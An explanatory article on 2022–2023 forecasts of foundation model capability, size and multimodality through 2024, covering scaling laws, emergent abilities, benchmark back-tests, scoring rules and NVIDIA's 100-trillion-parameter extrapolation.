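# Forecasts of foundation model progress through 2024: capabilities, model size and multimodality

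## What was being predicted, and the terms needed to follow it

Foundation models are artificial intelligence models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the best-known examples. In 2022 and 2023, researchers, companies, governments and members of forecasting websites made many predictions about whether, by the end of 2024, these models would keep getting more capable and larger, and whether models that had mostly handled text would also handle images, sound and video.

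Many forecasters expected foundation models to become more capable. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, published in October 2023, said that frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given date, would likely improve in the short term. But such a general forecast commits a forecaster to very little, since almost any gain in capability would confirm it.

### What a foundation model is

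Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for many others.

Developers build a foundation model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes huge amounts of text and repeatedly predicts a piece it has not yet seen, usually the next word. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The predictions start out random, and the training procedure adjusts the model in response to its errors. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a carefully chosen dataset, to suit it to a task or to shape how it behaves. According to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, pre-training uses the vast majority of the computing power and gives a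 model most of its core abilities.

Language models handle text as tokens, units roughly the length of a short word or part of one. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) also calls them learnable variables or weights. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. This increase of more than a hundredfold made it natural for forecasters to ask how many parameters the next models would have.

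Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can raise it by making the model larger, training on more tokens, or both. According to the UK government, the compute used in training grew by a factor of 55 million over the preceding decade, mostly because developers spent more money. Each year, better algorithms also roughly halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Models could therefore improve without getting larger, so forecasts of capability and forecasts of model size have to be read separately.

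A model's total parameter count also doesn't show how many parameters it uses at a time. A dense model uses all of them for every token, or piece of input, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some, so its total size exceeds its active size. Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral released in April 2024, has 141 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token.

Whether a question counts only dense models can decide how a forecast turns out. On Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, the title question of Matthew_Barnett's *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020) was not limited to dense models, and it resolved to yes in March 2022, almost four years before the deadline. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) kept the size and the deadline but counted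 only dense models, and forecasters at one point gave it a 28% chance.

Outsiders cannot check the size of some models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, left out the model's size and training compute, and Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* criticised the omission. RyanBeck (2022) had asked Metaculus users, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, and they estimated 1,765 billion parameters. The question resolved as "Ambiguous" in January 2025, so there is no official answer to score the estimate against.

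A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. The term covers anything from a model that answers written questions about a photograph to one that generates speech or video, so a forecast that models would "become multimodal" could come true even if they only gained image input. Models trained on both text and images already existed when Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021.

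### Three versions of the capability claim

Researchers mostly track capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks on which they score models. "Capabilities will improve" is a weak claim unless it names a measure, a threshold and a date, because there are so many benchmarks that scores on at least one are almost certain to rise in any given year. Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) listed 18 that were new to that edition alone.

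Particular skills are also hard to predict from general improvement. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that loss falls smoothly as models grow (the next section covers these scaling laws), while a single ability can stay flat and then jump. In their clearest example, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. Someone who had tested only the smallest versions would have had no reason to expect the full model's score. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

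At its weakest, then, the claim is that some benchmark score will rise by the end of 2024. A stronger version holds that models will reach a named score by then. romeodean (2024), in *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?*, supplied Metaculus users with a measure (a test of graduate-level science questions) and a date. A forecaster who adds a threshold, say 60%, has made a claim that can fail. Stronger again, in most cases, is the claim that progress will keep the pace of earlier years, because a year of real gains can refute it if the gains are smaller than before. (A forecaster can of course name a score so high that reaching it would take more than the old pace.)

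The pace of progress is hard to measure on a benchmark because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must slow near the top, whatever happens to the underlying ability. On MATH, a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, AI systems solved 6.9% of the problems when the test came out in 2021 and 84.3% in 2023, according to the Stanford AI Index. That is a gain of about 39 percentage points a year, and a third such year would have taken the score past 120%.

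Measures without a ceiling avoid this. Epoch AI, which published *Tracking large-scale AI models*, calculated that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. This forecast is precise and has a date, but it covers only the compute used to train a model and leaves open how capable the model will be.

Official forecasts sometimes mixed claims of very different strength. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* said that larger and better language models would "almost certainly" appear, and that the pace of development was "unlikely" to slow before 2025. The document's yardstick defines "almost certain" as 95–100% and "unlikely" as 25–35%. On that reading, the government saw roughly a 30% chance of a slowdown, and was far surer of some progress than of steady progress. The claim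 about better models was almost sure to come true. The claim about pace was more interesting, but it seems hard to score because the document named no measure of pace and acknowledged a lack of consensus on how to compare the performance of AI models.

### How forecasters state uncertainty and how others score it

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, this is a single probability. For a quantity, forecasters usually give percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and the median is the 50th percentile. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the probability, so the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval.

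One question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked for the cost of the most expensive AI training run. The forecast had a 25th percentile of $60 million, a median of $128 million and a 75th percentile of $214 million. The answer was $178 million, above the median but below the 75th percentile.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster can achieve calibration by quoting long-run averages, so a useful forecast must also be sharp, meaning that it concentrates probability on few outcomes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) recommends proper scoring rules partly because they assess both qualities at once.

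A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier score for yes-or-no questions is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

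Suppose the best score on an imaginary benchmark is 50% at the end of 2023, and the question is whether any model will reach 75% by the end of 2024. Ana gives this a probability of 70% and Ben gives it 95%.

| Penalty (invented example; lower is better) | Ana, 70% | Ben, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if a model reaches 75% | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score if none does | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic score if a model reaches 75% | 0.36 | 0.05 |
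| Logarithmic score if none does | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Suppose Ana believes 70% but considers copying Ben's 95% to look bold. If she reports 70%, her expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 95%, it is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. For any forecast p, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same rule with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.

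If the best score turns out to be 88%, Ben does better than Ana on this question, but one question cannot show whether 95% was reasonable. If Ana also gave a median of 80% and a 90% interval from 65% to 92%, the result is inside her interval and 8 points above her median. Statisticians often score numerical forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If a forecaster gives a single figure with no spread, the score is the distance between that figure and the outcome, so a guess of 80% would score 8 points here.

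Judging calibration requires many questions, preferably independent ones. Forecasts about AI in 2024 were not fully independent, because a handful of new models determined the outcomes of a large share of them. One unexpectedly good model could make many forecasts wrong at once.

### Where the leading models stood at the end of 2023

The leading general-purpose models were OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Google's Gemini, announced that December. Anthropic had released Claude 2.1 in November. The Stanford AI Index collected the best results on a range of benchmarks as of about January 2024.

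| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 academic subjects | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 84.3% | 90% |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images, charts and diagrams | 59.4% | 82.6% (experts) |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, hard to answer by web search | 41.0% | 65% (PhD-level experts) |
| SWE-bench | Real software problems from public code repositories | 4.8% | none given |

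These scores slightly overstate what the models can do on their own, since some come from a model with extra help. The GPQA figure, for example, is for GPT-4 with a search tool.

The room for improvement varied widely between benchmarks. MMLU was close to saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer measures progress, and its top score could rise by only 10 more points. There was even less room on grade-school mathematics (97% on a test called GSM8K) and short programming exercises (96.3% on HumanEval). On SWE-bench, models still had nearly all of the problems left to solve. A December 2023 prediction of "higher scores" therefore meant something quite different depending on the benchmark.

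GPT-4 and Gemini were already multimodal, able to handle images as well as text, and the Stanford AI Index noted that some such models could process audio. Separate systems, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Meta's MusicGen, did much of the image and music generation. Software agents, which use a model to carry out long series of actions, were weak. The UK government's discussion paper said they often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps.

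### Why the end of 2024 can serve as a test

Many forecasts came due at or near the end of 2024, so they can be compared with what happened. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in past tournaments) took part from June to October 2022. One question, recorded in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, was how much the computing power for the most expensive AI experiment would cost, with separate forecasts for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The organisers planned prizes for accuracy on the 2024 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), so participants had a reason to take the near date seriously.

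The organisers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, counts 38 of the tournament's 172 questions as resolved, with the next wave due in 2030. The resolution dates are not perfectly uniform, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the institute, describes the 38 as resolved by mid-2025. Some Metaculus questions were stricter about dates. *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024), for example, fixed a single day for deciding which company's public model led on MMLU.

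When romeodean's question on GPQA closed, the forecast stood at 87.6% and the answer was 87.7%. But forecasters could revise their figures until 31 December, and a forecast from the last day mostly reflects what is already known, so early forecasts are a better test of foresight. The 87.7% also cannot be compared directly with the 41.0% of a year before, because Metaculus lists 87.7% as the 2024 result for GPQA Diamond, a smaller selection of the questions, while the 41.0% is for the main set.

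## Predictions from scaling experiments

Training a very large model is so expensive that developers usually get only one attempt, so they try to predict how good it will be. Their main tool is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. Outsiders could use the same formulas to estimate how large the best models ought to become.

### How researchers find a scaling law

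Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. On their fit, ten times more compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%.

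Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend leveling off, but they pointed out that it eventually had to, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss cannot fall to zero. Two of their equations also contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, though the researchers thought these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the limit into their formula. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the final losses:

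L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, and B and β play the same roles there.

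People often call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results. Their published values were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and refitted the equation.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
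| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published β had been rounded down from 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone makes the data term about 13% too large. The original paper's narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was a warning sign, because such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. The original fit implies that models should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

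For example, Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected values, 70 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, so the formula's size term is 482.01 / 5,915 = 0.0815. The data term is calculated the same way. The table compares the result with that for Gopher, an earlier, larger model trained with roughly the same compute.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) |
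|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Limited size, A/Nᵅ | 0.0815 | 0.0503 |
| Limited data, B/Dᵝ | 0.0752 | 0.1321 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9739 | 1.9996 |

The formula therefore favours the smaller model, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran. On the MMLU exam questions, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This comparison tested extrapolation, since the largest model used to fit the formula had only 16 billion parameters. But it included just two large models, which also differed in some details of training. Their predicted losses differed by just over 1%, and a forecaster could not have used the formula alone to predict the 7.6-point gap on MMLU.

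Predictions also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs that used less compute and used it to predict runs that used more, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### What the laws implied for model size

The same formula gives the best model size for a fixed amount of compute. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. A developer who makes the model 1% larger can therefore afford about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then shrinks by about α percent and the data term grows by about β percent. The loss is lowest where these two changes cancel out:

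α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.0283 and the right side is 0.0275, so the model was close to the best size. For Gopher, they are 0.0175 and 0.0483, so a smaller model trained on more text would have done better.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α + β)). With the corrected values, the exponent is 0.51. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute because α and β are nearly equal.

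Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the exponent in two ways that did not use the formula. In one, they trained models of various sizes on each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget, which gave an exponent of 0.49. The other used whole training curves and gave 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. For a hundredfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 29 times larger, while 0.50 implies one 10 times larger.

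| Law | Exponent for size | Best model size after 100 times more compute | Training tokens after 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 29 times larger | 3.5 times more |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 0.50 | 10 times larger | 10 times more |

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their runs, whatever their length, and this made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small. Hoffmann and colleagues then compared the two rules directly by training a model of the size that each recommended for 10²¹ FLOP. The model sized by their own rule, with 2.8 billion parameters, performed better than the one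 sized by Kaplan's, with 4.74 billion.

Forecasts of model size depended heavily on which scaling law the forecaster used. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Someone who used Kaplan's rule to scale GPT-3 up to 100 times that compute would have expected a model of about 5 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for the same compute was about 500 billion. The different exponents explain only part of this tenfold gap. The rest arises because GPT-3, the starting point, was already too large for its compute by the later law.

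The law can also turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of size. If the top models of 2024 used 10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI's calculation suggested, the best dense model would have had roughly 900 billion parameters and needed about 19 trillion tokens. A dense model of 100 trillion parameters, the subject of the stricter Metaculus question, would have needed around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 10,000 times more, and it makes the 28% that forecasters once gave the question look generous. (A developer could still have built such a model and trained it on far too little text.)

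The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but does not include the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers have a reason to train smaller models on more data than it implies. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, so even their own estimates of that size may have been too large.

### OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4

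The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own computer code that was not in the training data. It trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the final loss, C is compute and c is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from it, and reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

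OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability, measured by its pass rate (the share of attempts that work) on HumanEval's short programming exercises. Before training finished, OpenAI registered predictions based on models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

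This is stronger evidence than a curve drawn afterwards, because OpenAI wrote the predictions down first, but it is narrow. OpenAI chose which forecasts to present and published the results as graphs, without a numerical error. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, not GPT-4's headline HumanEval score of 67.0%. It also omitted some exercises, because the method has no pass rate to extrapolate unless every small model solves an exercise at least once in a large number of attempts. The method can therefore forecast improvement only on tasks that the small models already solve occasionally.

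OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example where extrapolating from earlier models would have failed. The task tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 improved instead.

### Why predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

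Loss is an average over huge numbers of tokens, most of which have little to do with any one skill. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve results on useful tasks. Soon afterwards, accuracy on three-digit addition jumped in the largest GPT-3 model, even though loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities, which it called "emergent", are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and cannot be predicted from the smaller ones. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then climb well above it. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design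 was to blame and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and at most about five times Chinchilla's compute, later beat chance without that redesign, so the developers had misread the earlier flat scores.

The parameter count at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list above-chance results on MMLU at 280 billion parameters for Gopher but at 70 billion for Chinchilla, so forecasters cannot rely on a fixed threshold.

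Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

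| Chance of getting each token right (invented example) | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 85% | 44% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers starts near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets make the rise look even more sudden. If a model is right once in a thousand tries, it will usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

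Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how it is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size, and when they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

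This explains many of the jumps well and may help forecasters. If they can predict p for a task, they can calculate when the whole-answer score will rise sharply. OpenAI's use of the logarithm of the pass rate follows a similar logic. But users care about the whole answer, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw the loss improve while the score stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what scale the score would rise.

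Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a second exam benchmark, using accuracy and two continuous measures. Performance on all three measures began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. A threshold in loss is more useful to a forecaster than a threshold in size, because loss is easier to predict than size. But forecasters must first find the threshold, and results from models that have not reached it give little indication of where it lies.

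*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the dispute over emergence, including whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. For forecasting, the answer matters less than which score the forecasting question uses. If the question is about accuracy, a smooth curve for another measure helps only if forecasters can reliably convert that measure into accuracy.

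Forecasts for multiple-choice tests often fail at that conversion. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. A model first assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could write. Researchers then compare this with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, and mark the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability.

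A larger model can give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does, yet get a question wrong that the smaller one got right. The probability of the right answer might rise from 2% to 4%, for instance, while that of a tempting wrong answer rises from 1% to 5%. In the main example that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give, a set of school science questions, the raw probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% once they took the wrong answers into account, and fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong. The Brier score was also hard to predict, even though it is a smooth measure and had smoothed out some of the jumps in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

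### Back-tests of benchmark predictions

Researchers can measure forecasting errors with a back-test, in which they fit a curve to weaker models and check it against stronger ones that already exist.

David Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, fitted curves relating training compute to benchmark scores, using eleven types of model that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. His predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks were better than chance but off by 18 points on average, so a task forecast at 70% could easily score 52% or 88%. Averages are easier to predict because scores above the forecast on some tasks offset scores below it on others.

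Compute is also an imperfect guide when comparing models from different developers, since some developers get more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to solve this problem by analyzing the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks. They found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation. The largest, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone. Within a family of models, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They then used the three factors to predict scores on harder tasks, with an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

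For their main back-test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and set a lower compute limit for the two arithmetic ones. The predictions were far more accurate than ones based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues suggest that some apparent jumps are steep but smooth curves that researchers had sampled at only a few points.

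They also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on two tests of software agents. This is impressive for such a complex skill, but each test had only one or two held-out models. In their most convincing check, they published their formulas in May 2024 and later applied them to 20 models released by September, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the predictions held up.

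This method is of limited use for forecasting AI in 2024 because it predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on simpler ones, so someone has to build and test the model first. A forecaster looking further ahead would have to predict those scores too, and the errors would add up.

Later papers disagree about how to predict benchmark performance. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, concluded that the standard laws for loss cannot model performance on individual tasks, and added a second step that converts a task-specific loss into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues instead that a simple law can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute.

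In a back-test on one benchmark, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted a model's pass rates from those of models trained with less compute. The predictions were useful when the smaller models' compute was within a factor of about 100 of the target's, and unreliable beyond that. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast covered a factor of 1,000, which suggests that its success may have depended on closely matched training runs and a careful choice of exercises.

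*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports much smaller errors than Owen found, averaging 3.56% across 66 tasks for S-shaped scaling curves and 1.99% for a neural network trained to make the predictions. These figures are not comparable with Owen's, because the neural network could use a model's accuracy from earlier in its training. The paper also notes that performance on some tasks levels off or even gets worse with scale, so no single type of curve fits them all.

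On balance, the back-tests support forecasts of average scores across benchmarks over a tenfold or perhaps hundredfold increase in compute, but forecasts for a single benchmark only with wide intervals.

### What scaling experiments cannot show

A scaling law doesn't predict when a model will be trained. If a developer made Chinchilla ten times larger and trained it on ten times more text, the corrected formula puts its loss at 1.886, down from 1.974. That would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the formula can't predict whether or when anyone would use that much compute. Even OpenAI's forecast concerned a training run that had already started. To make a forecast for the end of 2024, a forecaster also has to predict how quickly compute will grow.

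New training methods are a harder problem, because each scaling law describes models built in a particular way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions. Much depends on the training they get after the initial stage. The paper therefore tries to predict the score attainable with a given amount of compute, rather than the score of a typical model.

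Experiments on small models can also make a good method look useless. Wei and colleagues report that prompting a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers to mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP, so a researcher who tried this only on small models might have dropped it. Ruan and colleagues predicted the gains from this technique using weaker models, but they already knew the technique existed. Forecasters in 2022 could not have fitted a curve to the reasoning models that arrived in 2024.

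Scaling laws also could not predict whether foundation models would become multimodal. Kaplan and colleagues thought similar laws might hold for images, audio and video, and proposed testing this, but even a perfectly accurate law for images would not predict whether a company would add image input to its chatbot.

A correct forecast of a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how useful a model is. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on short programming exercises from HumanEval well, but when the best systems were close to the maximum score on that benchmark, they still failed almost all of the real software problems in SWE-bench.

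## Extrapolated trends in parameters, computing power and data

A scaling law does not predict a date, so forecasters who needed one usually extrapolated from past models. They plotted each model's size or compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date and extended the line. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months.

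Researchers can test a scaling law by training another model and checking whether its loss falls on the curve. They can't test a trend over time this way, because it mostly reflects how much companies chose to spend and which designs they believed in, and nobody can rerun those years under other conditions. The trend can also shift as soon as companies change their plans.

### NVIDIA's forecast of 100 trillion parameters

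In the best-known extrapolation of model size, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an April 2021 keynote that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months (NVIDIA, 2021). He expected multi-trillion-parameter models in 2022 and models of more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023. His slide plotted seven language models, from ELMo with 94 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. He also compared parameter counts with the human brain's roughly 125 trillion synapses, but called this "a very loose comparison".

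GPT-3, released in May 2020, is 1,862 times larger than ELMo, released in February 2018. That is about 28-fold growth a year, or one doubling every 2.5 months, as Huang said. Reaching 100 trillion parameters from GPT-3 takes a further 571-fold increase, which requires about 12-fold growth a year if the deadline is the start of 2023 and about sixfold if it is the end. NVIDIA had therefore already allowed for a considerable slowdown. At the old pace, the first 100-trillion-parameter model would have arrived in spring 2022.

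The earlier growth rate of 28-fold a year was itself uncertain because it depended heavily on GPT-3, which was ten times larger than Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model released only three months earlier. If the trend line ends at Turing-NLG instead, the rate falls to about 13-fold a year.

Larger collections of models gave much slower trends. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 survey by some of the same researchers, which found that parameter counts in most fields of AI had doubled every 18 to 24 months since 2000. For language models, growth had sped up between 2016 and 2018 to a doubling every 4 to 8 months. The table extrapolates from GPT-3 to the end of 2023 at each of these rates.

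| Trend | Doubling time | Implied size at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's stated pace | 2.5 months | 26,000 trillion |
| Language models, fast end | 4 months | 300 trillion |
| Language models, slow end | 8 months | 7 trillion |
| All fields since 2000 | 18 to 24 months | 0.6 to 0.9 trillion |

Each row extends real data in a straight line, and the results differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Outside estimates, examined in the next section, put GPT-4 below 2 trillion parameters, between the last two rows. By those estimates, NVIDIA's figure was about 50 times too high for the leading model of 2023.

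Model sizes fell behind the forecast within months. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) count only two major increases in size after GPT-3. The larger was NVIDIA's own Megatron-Turing NLG, announced in October 2021 with 530 billion parameters. Even the most gradual path to 100 trillion by the end of 2023 would have required about 2 trillion by October 2021.

Huang also gave a reason for doubt when he said that training a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months on Selene, NVIDIA's own supercomputer and the fifth fastest in the world. Training a model 100 times larger on the same amount of text would take about 100 Selenes for the same period. Each Selene consists of four of the systems that NVIDIA was selling for $7 million to $60 million, so the hardware would have cost $3 billion to $24 billion at 2021 prices. NVIDIA sold the hardware, so it had a commercial interest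 in models becoming enormous. A year later, Hoffmann and colleagues published a scaling law that removed much of the reason to build such models.

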